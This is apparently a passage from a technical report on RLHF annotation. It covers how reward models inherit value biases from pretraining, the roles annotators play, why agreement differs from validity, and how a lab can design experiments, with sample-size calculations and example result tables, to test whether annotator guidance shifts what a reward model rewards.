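In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on either Llama, from Meta, or Gemma, from Google. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among their ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five words about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom.

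Different developers might have used different labels, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again. It was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. When they varied the amount of data, removing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs.

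This is consistent with the proof by Dumoulin and colleagues, which assumes unlimited labels on every possible pair. Real datasets may contain few pairs that compare love with freedom, and where the labels are uninformative, the reward model's scores depend on the starting model. One-word answers are an unusual test, though, and how a reward model scores them may be weak evidence of how it scores a page of medical advice.

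A bias can also come from the outputs annotators happened to see. If good answers tend to share a feature that doesn't make them better, the reward model learns to reward that feature too, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

Inherited bias can't explain the delivery-van results, because those rewards didn't start from a language model. It is a serious rival explanation for almost any bias found in a chatbot's reward model. What separates the possible sources is how the bias responds when one thing changes and everything else stays the same:

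| Source of the bias | Change the protocol | Change the starting model | Collect more labels the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol | Bias changes | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| The pretrained model | Bias mostly remains | Bias changes | Bias usually shrinks |
| The outputs shown | Bias mostly remains | Bias mostly remains | Bias remains |

The most informative experiment would train two starting models on labels from each of two protocols, using the same outputs throughout. If guided labels raise the score of cautious answers by a similar amount in both models, the protocol is the likely cause. If the Gemma-based model favours caution under both protocols and the Llama-based model doesn't under either, the labels probably aren't the cause. Changing the outputs, for example by adding good answers that lack the suspect feature, would test whether the outputs are responsible.

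Even a bias that changes with the protocol may not come from a systematic shift in the labels. A confusing screen might only add noise to the labels, which might make the reward model rely more on length or on whatever it inherited from pretraining. The rising length correlation in Wu's experiments is weak evidence of this. To rule it out, researchers would have to check whether the labels favored longer or more cautious answers more often under one protocol than under the other.

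## When is a change caused by guidance an improvement?

Guidance can change a reward model without making it worse. For example, if annotators have been rewarding invented facts, an instruction that stops them ought to change the labels. Whether a change caused by guidance is an improvement depends on what the labels should represent, which could be the developer's standards, the facts or public opinion.

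### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every output. They should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with.

In the evidence role, labels give designers a reason to change their minds. A label can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Annotators who report on facts need relevant knowledge. Those who report on a community's views must be good judges of what others think or belong to a representative sample.

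In the authority role, annotators' choices give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the annotators are no more likely than anyone else to be right. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to the arrangement.

The roles call for different guidance:

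| Role | Good guidance | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Teaches the designers' standard, with examples and corrections | Leads annotators to labels the designers would reject |
| Evidence about facts | Provides sources, tools or expertise | Makes a wrong answer look right |
| Evidence about a community's views | Makes the question clear and leaves the answer open | Favours one of the answers |
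| Authority | Explains the options and their consequences | Steers people towards the result the designers want |

Worked examples are therefore useful when annotators serve as an extension of the designers, but they undermine annotators' role as an authority. Coyne calls mixing these two roles "flatly inconsistent", because selecting annotators who agree with the designers, training them on examples and overruling them all remove the independence that authority requires. Annotators can sometimes serve as both extension and evidence. If the designers want the model to follow community standards, annotators carry out that wish by reporting those standards accurately.

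### One instruction in each role

Suppose someone who has slept badly since a divorce asks a chatbot whether valerian tea will help. One answer is long and sympathetic but says that valerian is proven to work. The other says in two sentences that the evidence is weak and suggests talking to a doctor. Out of 100 annotators, 60 prefer the sympathetic answer. After the developer adds an instruction to penalise unsupported claims, only 30 prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sympathetic answer's reward is 0.41 higher before the instruction, and the short answer's is 0.85 higher after it.

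If the annotators' role is extension, this is an improvement if the designers would also choose the short answer after reading both. They might not if they wrote the rule to stop invented statistics, because annotators also applied it to "you'll get through this", which is an unsupported claim if taken literally. The designers can therefore disagree with labels that follow from a rule they support.

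The guided labels are better evidence of which answer in this pair is more accurate. But because the rule is about support rather than truth, on another pair it could lead annotators to prefer a wrong answer with several sources to a correct answer with none. Even if the labels were always right about accuracy, they wouldn't show which answer is better overall.

The guided labels are probably worse evidence of what the public prefers. But some of the 60 may not have known that the claim about valerian was unsupported. Suppose that telling them only this reduces support for the warm answer from 60 to 45. These 15 changes arguably make the labels a better record of what people want. The instruction to penalise the claim changes another 15 because it also sets how much an error should count against sympathy, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

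If the annotators are meant to have authority, the instruction takes the decision away from them, even if they would have reached the same result. It would be different if a representative group had adopted the rule. Coyne discusses one such method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chooses the principles and an AI model applies them.

A company that gives this instruction and then announces that people prefer accurate answers would be presenting its own standard as public opinion. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make the annotators, rather than the company, appear responsible for harmful outputs.

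Coyne mainly recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing a role for each. Here, knowledgeable annotators could provide evidence about accuracy, while the company sets the tone, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. On politically controversial subjects, Coyne favours the authority role. Separating the qualities would make the labels easier to interpret, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh warmth against accuracy. Coyne accepts this and says the same three roles apply to that decision.

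### Can guidance leave values unchanged?

The developer might reply that the instruction changes only how annotators express their preferences, not what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this about their delivery-van experiments. The claim is fairly easy to defend there because the researchers fixed the reward, so training could change only how participants used it.

A person can judge a lottery by outcomes (winning is better than losing) or by decisions (buying a ticket was a mistake) without changing their values. The researchers suggest that a learner could gain more from both kinds of label than from either alone.

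The two answers about valerian have no predetermined reward, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether the instruction changed what annotators value or only what they record.

The distinction may not apply to annotators who have never weighed sympathy against accuracy in a chatbot's answer. If they form a judgment while answering, they have no earlier judgment that the guidance could leave unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe human judgments in RLHF as closer to survey measurements than to observations of stable preferences, which makes it hard to extend their claim from vans to chatbots.

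A lab could withdraw the instruction and see what people choose next. If they return to the warm answers, they were probably just complying. If they don't, the guidance may have changed their values, or they may still be following it out of habit.

Asking people directly what they value is a weaker test. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities PRISM participants said they valued with the qualities they rewarded in answers, using text measures designed to measure the same qualities. The average alignment was near zero, although specific requests about length did track how much weight people gave it.

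When labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, it hardly matters whether guidance changes annotators' values or only the preferences they express, because designers need the right labels whether or not annotators agree with them. When labels are meant as evidence of public opinion, both are a problem. If guidance changes only what annotators express, the labels don't reflect what they value. If it changes their values, they may no longer resemble the public they were recruited to represent. The developer could answer that the public would change its mind too, given the same information and time to think. That is a reasonable defence of giving annotators balanced information, but a poor defence of telling them which answer to prefer.

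### Why agreement is not validity

Developers often judge guidance by whether it makes annotators agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) showed how much guidance can affect agreement. The study randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
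|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines got people to apply one standard. A badly chosen standard could have produced a kappa just as high.

Röttger and colleagues think the right approach depends on the purpose. A social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, and agreement is a useful though imperfect sign that annotators are applying it. A researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful should expect disagreement. For that purpose, they argue, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the data are.

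*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by violence. The team worked hard to reach high agreement and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would recognise as a measure of violence.

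*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains such results with a distinction from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. Agreement among annotators is one sign of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity, because annotators can share a flawed assumption or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

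Harvey and colleagues used 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can look like poor agreement in the data but may need different remedies. A more precise rule can remove ambiguity, but it may only hide disagreement caused by differences in taste.

Agreement with an answer key can also mislead when an item has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing an AI model to rate toxic comments. The usual method, which checks candidate models against a single human label for each item, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

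### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how much disagreement in preference data reflects differences that a developer might want to keep. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, and called preferences diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, so training on it would have excluded many of these diverging pairs.

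The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
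| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous requests influence more than 75% of the disagreements. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small. The researchers built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset and checked them on another 50, where they agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

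Guidance could reasonably remove some of the disagreement in the last row, for instance by helping annotators notice an invented fact. But a rule about length would mostly favor one taste over another.

To see how reward models handle contested pairs, the team trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it favoured, on pairs it had not trained on.

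| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly saw a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |

The reward models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs with a clear winner. Training on all the labels made them less confident on both kinds of pair but hardly helped them distinguish the two. When the researchers used small score differences to identify contested pairs, these models did slightly worse than guessing, scoring 0.44 to 0.49 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

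Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each answer. It identified contested pairs somewhat better, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models.

These results support guidance in one respect. If an ordinary reward model will favour one side of a disagreement anyway, a written rule that outsiders can read and criticise may be a better way to choose that side than relying on whichever annotators the lab happened to hire. This argument works well when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment. But if their labels are meant to show what the public prefers, the model's tendency to favour one side is a better reason to change the model than to add guidance. Even a model that predicts the spread of preferences can't recover the original disagreement if guidance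 has already turned a 60–40 split into 95–5.

### When instructions create false disagreement

Two annotators who want the same thing from a chatbot may give different labels because they interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in that case the developer should improve the question instead of personalising the model as if the annotators' preferences differed.

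*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes a similar point about judging whether one sentence follows from another. It attributes some of the disagreement between annotators to guidelines that are imprecise or don't cover unusual cases. Clearer instructions can fix this design flaw.

Annotators may also be unsure which role they have. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's instructions left open whether annotators should apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards, and suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement in RLHF projects.

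So guidance that raises agreement can be an improvement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should reduce errors through training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces, while preserving variation that comes from real ambiguity or differing values. It is difficult to tell errors from this kind of variation.

Researchers often revise the guidelines during a pilot and treat any remaining disagreement as real. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) did this with about 50 pilot samples, then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, and the paper takes this as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. But a vague rule with two plausible readings will usually split five people three to two or four to one, so this check could easily miss it.

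A more informative test clarifies the question without supplying the answer. For example, the instruction "Choose the answer you would want if you had asked this yourself" specifies whose point of view annotators should take, but not how to weigh warmth against accuracy. If agreement rises, some of the earlier disagreement was probably false. If it rises only when the instructions specify which quality matters more, the disagreement was probably real. The short definition in the hate-speech experiment did not raise agreement. This suggests that people differed over more than the meaning of the term, although the definition may have been too brief to help.

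Kraus and Kroll recommend using pilot studies to find out whether clarification can resolve a disagreement or whether the task depends on personal judgment. They also warn that overly rigid rules can keep annotators from using the ordinary understanding the researchers need.

### Measures for each role

The measure of extension is how often annotators' labels match the designers' own on new pairs. Designers should label these pairs without seeing the annotators' choices. If they only check whether an annotator's label follows the written rule, they may approve an overly literal reading of the rule that they would have rejected if they had compared the two answers themselves.

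When labels serve as evidence about facts, a change is an improvement if the labels match known answers more often. As Harvey and colleagues observe, a developer who knew the truth about every item wouldn't need annotators, so this check can cover only a subset. Expert labels are often the best available substitute for the truth, but they can be wrong. The subset should include pairs in which the longer, warmer answer is the accurate one. Otherwise an annotator who always chooses the shorter answer could get a perfect score.

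If labels are meant to show a population's preferences, they should match what a representative sample prefers once people have the relevant facts and time to think. The comparison should use the share choosing each answer, because the majority answer doesn't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split. Coyne advises against using either agreement between annotators or the designers' labels as the check. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person chooses and fits their related attitudes. A view that passes these tests is a better target than a first reaction, though whoever selects the "relevant facts" can still influence it.

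The same comparison can show whether guidance changed the outcome for annotators with authority, but not whether they had any authority, because a developer could predict the public's considered view perfectly without giving anyone a say. To show that the annotators had authority, the developer would have to show that they could have rejected the rule about unsupported claims and that their rejection would have counted.

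## How can a lab test whether its protocol changes the reward model?

A lab can run two versions of its protocol on the same outputs, train reward models on the labels from each, and compare what those models reward. But people, outputs and training runs also vary, and any of them could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the protocol.

A hypothetical lab wants to add the line "Prefer the answer that covers more of the question" to its annotator instructions. It hopes annotators will stop choosing answers that ignore half the request, but worries that they will just choose longer ones.

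### Before any labels arrive

The lab should first write down the feature and direction of the shift it suspects, such as a stronger preference for longer responses, and the smallest change that would matter. Two reward models can differ in hundreds of ways, and some of those differences will look striking by chance.

Five percentage points is a sensible minimum difference for the test to detect. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time instead of 50%, the reward model learns a bonus of 0.20 for the longer answer. At an optimisation strength of 10, that bonus would raise a language model's share of long answers from 50% to 88%.

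Next, the lab fixes one set of prompts and answers so that every arm judges the same material, unlike in the van experiment with numbers on the screen. The set should include pairs where the longer answer is better, worse, and about equal in quality, so that the lab can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for good answers. The software should place answers on the left or right at random, and the lab should keep some prompts out of training so that it can compare the finished models on them.

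Software then randomly assigns each annotator to an arm. Any screening test comes before this step, so that excluding people who fail can't make the arms differ. For the same reason, the analysis should keep everyone in their assigned arm, even those who skipped the instructions.

### Two arms with the same protocol

The lab should run its existing protocol in two separate arms. Any difference between them comes from something other than the protocol.

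Researchers who train models have started to use a similar check. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes as if the same recipe would always give the same score. It then reran one recipe with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the order of training examples. Scores varied between runs roughly twice as much as the usual error bar implied.

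With the sample size worked out below, two identical arms would differ by more than 3.5 points about one time in 20. One pair of arms gives only one example of a chance difference, so the lab should also use a computer to shuffle annotators between arms thousands of times and count how often the shuffled arms differ at least as much as the real ones. The shuffle has to keep each annotator's labels together, because shuffling labels individually would understate how much arms can differ by chance.

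The second control arm is still useful because it can expose mistakes that shuffling can't. If a bug sends all the evening workers to one arm, shuffling may make the resulting difference look like a real effect of the protocol. A difference between the two supposedly identical control arms would give the lab a reason to look for a bug.

### How many labels?

If about half of all labels favour the longer answer, the number of independent labels each arm needs is

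n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With p = 0.5 and a difference of 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570.

As in the van experiments, labels from one person resemble each other, so the lab needs more than n labels per arm. If the correlation between one person's labels (the intraclass correlation) is 0.05 and each person gives 50 labels, the lab must multiply n by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each arm then needs about 5,410 labels, or 109 people.

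| Labels per person | Multiplier | Labels per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,410 | 109 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 17,170 | 86 |

Going from 50 to 200 labels per person triples the total number of labels and reduces each arm by only 23 people. The 0.05 is an assumption, and a lab should replace it with an estimate from its own past data. At 0.10, 50 labels per person would require about 185 people per arm.

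Using the same pairs in both arms reduces these numbers a little. The longer answer might win 80% of the time on one pair and 20% on another, so if the arms use different pairs, one arm may happen to get more that favour length. Comparing the arms pair by pair on the same pairs removes that source of variation.

Suppose the longer answer's win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 points. This variation accounts for a quarter of the variance in the labels (0.0625 out of 0.25). If labels are independent, having both arms judge the same pairs would cut the number of labels needed by a quarter, to about 1,180. With 50 labels per person, it would only cut the number of people from 109 to 101, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which people are assigned to which arm. To reduce that uncertainty, the lab could have everyone judge ten pairs under the old protocol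 before assignment, then measure each person's change from that baseline.

### Separating instructions, examples and live help

Suppose the lab also wants to add solved examples and a chat line where annotators can ask for help. Comparing the full new protocol with the old one could reveal a shift but not which addition caused it.

In a factorial design, each annotator has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the three additions, which produces eight possible combinations. Half of the annotators see the examples, whatever else they get, so the lab can estimate the examples' average effect by comparing the two halves. With 109 people in each half, 218 people are enough to estimate the average effects of all three additions. Testing each addition in its own arm against a shared control would take four groups of 109, or 436 people.

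The design can also show whether additions work differently together. These invented figures give the share of labels for the longer answer:

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 50% | 52% |
| New instruction added | 51% | 59% |

Solved examples add 2 points under the old instructions and 8 under the new ones. Perhaps the winning answer in each example is long, and the new line in the instructions leads annotators to think length is the point. Detecting an interaction like this takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The lab may not be able to afford that many, but it can avoid assuming that the effects add up.

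Each combination has only about 27 people, which is probably too few to train a useful reward model. The lab can instead train one set of models on data from the half who saw the examples and another on data from the half who didn't.

If the help is live, the lab also needs to randomly assign participants to several facilitators. If one facilitator helps the whole arm, the lab can't distinguish the effect of help from the effect of that facilitator's taste. Suppose facilitators differ in how far they push people towards long answers, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with ten facilitators, the average push would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (5/√10), which would cut the power of the 109-person comparison from 80% to about 56%.

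The lab should use as many facilitators as it can, assign annotators to them at random and record who helped whom. It could also have the facilitators label some of the pairs beforehand. If annotators start to choose as their own facilitator did, the facilitators are passing on their personal taste.

### Repeated pairs and known answers

A lab can show each person some pairs twice, preferably days apart. If a new protocol makes people more consistent without changing how often they choose the longer answer, it has probably reduced noise. With 109 people per arm and five repeated pairs per person, each arm has 545 repeats, enough to detect a difference between arms of about 7 percentage points in how often people make the same choice both times.

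Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much such repeats reveal about an annotator. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Even careful judgments may vary, by an amount δ that runs from 0 (fixed) to 1 (no better than a coin flip). Then

chance of giving the same label twice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Someone who is careful on 80% of pairs, with δ at 0.1, repeats their label 86% of the time.

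The usual alternative is to have an expert check the labels, but this works badly on close pairs. If careful annotators and the expert each have a 60% chance of preferring A, a careful annotator matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell good work from bad, even under optimistic assumptions.

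Repeats measure only the product η(1 − δ), so a 70% repeat rate could come from an annotator who is careless on most pairs but has firm preferences on the rest, or from one who is always careful but has unsettled preferences. Repeats also can't detect an annotator who always picks the longer answer, since that person's repeat rate is 100%.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to detect non-attitudes, varying the wording of equivalent items to detect constructed preferences, and randomising the order to detect people who settle for the first acceptable answer. To catch consistent misreadings of the question, the lab would have to interview people about what they thought it meant.

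Labs also mix in "golden questions", ordinary-looking pairs with a known answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using an existing reward model to find pairs with an obvious winner, then having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs it was most certain about. They recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred of these questions. In a test with 90 annotators, golden questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than instructions such as "Please select the first option".

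But if the existing reward model gives higher scores to long answers, its most certain pairs may be those where the longer answer wins. Golden questions drawn from those pairs could then screen out people who prefer short answers, so the lab should check the answer lengths before using the questions.

### Several reward models per arm

A lab needs to train more than one reward model per arm, because training is partly random. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one short answer about who created Superman varied widely.

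Reward models with similar accuracy can still prefer different answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size, varying the seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. On one set of dialogue preferences, the smallest models' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Yet on both that task and a summarisation task, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

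The power formula also gives the number of seeds, with the variance between training runs in place of p(1 − p). For reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, so each condition needs 16 seeds to detect a 5-point difference and about 99 to detect a 2-point one. Reward model accuracy may vary less between runs. If its standard deviation were 0.7 points, eight seeds per condition would be enough to detect a 1-point difference. A bias towards length may vary more than accuracy does, so the lab should first train a few models and measure how much that bias varies.

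Results from three seeds can easily be misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning objectives with three seeds each. The measured effect was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one objective, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. Either objective could have come out ahead, depending on which runs were compared.

Training a hundred models with different seeds doesn't make up for having only ten annotators, because every model still reflects those ten people. The lab can train each model with a new seed on a new random draw of the arm's annotators, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The spread across models then covers chance both in training and in who took part.

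### Comparing what the models reward

The lab should compare score gaps between two answers to the same prompt rather than average scores, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the gaps. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared scores and gaps in ten identically trained models that scored answers from 1 to 20. On chat prompts, the preferred answer's score had a median variance of 3.81 across models. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers varied less, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning.

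The most direct test uses pairs of answers that differ in one feature. A writer pads a 100-word answer to 200 words without adding information, and every reward model scores both versions. Even the control models may score the two versions differently, since padding makes an answer tedious. The lab therefore calculates the score gap between the versions for each group of models, and measures the protocol's effect as the difference between the guided models' gap and the control models' gap.

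Hand-edited pairs can sound unnatural, so the lab should also use ordinary answers and fit a regression for each reward model:

score gap = a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in caution) + c × (difference in accuracy) + error

If a, the weight on length, is larger in the guided arm, the reward models trained in that arm reward length more when caution and accuracy are equal. This comparison works only if length, caution and accuracy vary separately across the pairs.

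Guidance may also increase a simply by making annotators more decisive, which widens every gap. Dividing a by c corrects for this because the ratio compares length with accuracy on the same scale.

The lab should then test each arm's models on new labels from both arms. If each set of models does best on labels from its own protocol, the models have learned something specific to that protocol. The test labels should come from annotators who didn't provide training labels, because otherwise the advantage may come from the models having learned those annotators' habits. If there is no such advantage, that is only weak evidence that the protocol has no effect, as *Annotation Sensitivity* showed with hate-speech models.

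Finally, the lab should compare the reward models on the same candidate answers. For each new prompt, it generates one set of 16 answers and selects the answer each model scores highest. It measures the length of the selected answers and has them judged against a standard independent of both protocols. If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, that standard could be the designers' own blind choices.

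The judge also needs to be independent. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged the outputs with a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same data as the models it was judging and might have shared their errors. So they added a second judge, a prompted language model that hadn't seen those labels. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, eight times per order.

### Finding shifts nobody predicted

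Two methods can help a lab look for shifts it didn't think to test for, like the one that followed the "to start with" question in the van experiments.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) uses a language model to guess the rules behind a set of labels. The model reads each pair with its label and generates rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the data, and the method keeps those that predict more labels correctly than incorrectly.

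As a test, Findeis and colleagues flipped every label in a set of 648 human preference pairs. A language model given rules learned from half of the pairs matched 61% of the flipped labels in the other half, compared with 34% without the rules. The rules captured the reversal, but the model still got about four in ten labels wrong. In 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots, the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched users' choices in 57.1% of the cases where it applied.

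In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the answers instead of the labels. They turn each answer into a numerical vector and subtract one answer's vector from the other's. They break down the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features. It learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it, and a regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices when answer length is held constant.

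The method misses a good deal, by its developers' own measurements:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Features whose descriptions passed an accuracy test | 19.6 of 32 on average |
| Share of a reward model's improvement over guessing that the features captured | 67% on average, but 30% on HH-RLHF |
| Annotators' written reasons that matched an active feature | 60.4%, against 33.3% for inactive features chosen at random |
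| Top features that significantly predicted choices | 43 of 50, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI |

Neither method shows why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of rules may explain the same labels equally well. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points in Community Alignment, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to those prompts, not because annotators disliked it. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the vectors probably don't record whether an answer is right. A lab could therefore miss a change in how much annotators care about accuracy.

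Newer tools are also incomplete. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that names dimensions of preference in plain language. The method's 15 dimensions for chatbot answers covered only about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with roughly 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

The lab can learn the features once, from the pairs that all the arms share, and then check whether each feature predicts choices differently in the guided arm. With 32 features and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance, so the lab should look for differences using half of its annotators and confirm them with the other half. It should also run the same check on the two identical arms, where any difference it finds is a false alarm.

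The rarer a feature is, the larger an effect on it must be for the test to detect it. If a feature appears in one pair in ten, an arm with 5,450 labels has about 545 that bear on it, enough to detect a shift of roughly 9 points.

### Cost, and a smaller version

If three arms of 109 people each label 50 pairs per person, the lab collects 16,350 labels. At 90 seconds per label and $20 an hour (both invented figures), that would take about 409 hours and cost $8,200. With long answers, at the 419 seconds per pair that CH-Wang and colleagues recorded, the same design would take about 1,900 hours and cost $38,000, not including pay for any facilitators.

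The reward models can be small. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters predicted 68.6% of new choices and one with 8 billion predicted 68.7%. A lab should still repeat the final comparison at the size it uses, because a larger model may learn a different bias from the same labels.

A lab with little money could test one suspected shift with two arms of 60 people, with every person judging the same 20 close pairs. This takes 2,400 labels, costs about $1,200 at the same rates, and would detect a shift of about 8 points. Instead of running a second control arm, the lab can shuffle annotators on a computer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items when full checks cost too much. Two or three repeated items per person would at least catch a large drop in consistency.

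The small experiment yields too few labels to train a good reward model, but the lab can reuse a large dataset it already has. If the experiment shows that the new line makes people choose the longer answer 8 points more often on close pairs, the lab can flip enough labels on similar pairs in the old data to imitate that shift. It then trains reward models on the original and altered versions and compares them. This estimates how much of the shift would remain after full-scale training, provided the flips resemble the changes people would make.

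Flipping a small number of well-chosen preference labels can change a reward model substantially. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) often voted for unsafe answers over refusals. When the researchers flipped up to 1,000 of these labels in a dataset drawn from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%.

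### Reading a set of results

Suppose the imaginary lab runs the full version with its new line about covering more of the question. In 20 of each person's 50 pairs, experts consider the two answers equally good, but one is about 100 words longer. The reward model figures are averages over eight models per arm.

| Measure | Old instructions | Old instructions, second arm | New line added |
|---|---|---|---|
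| Agreement between annotators | 66% | 67% | 78% |
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 75% | 76% | 84% |
| Longer answer chosen when quality is equal | 51% | 50% | 60% |
| Score gap, accurate minus inaccurate answer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| Score gap for 100 extra words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Score gap, padded minus original answer | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on new labels, old instructions | 68% | 68% | 66% |
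| Accuracy on new labels, new line | 73% | 73% | 77% |
| Average length of best-of-16 picks | 210 words | 214 words | 290 words |
| Pick preferred to the first arm's pick by outside judges | – | 50% | 45% |

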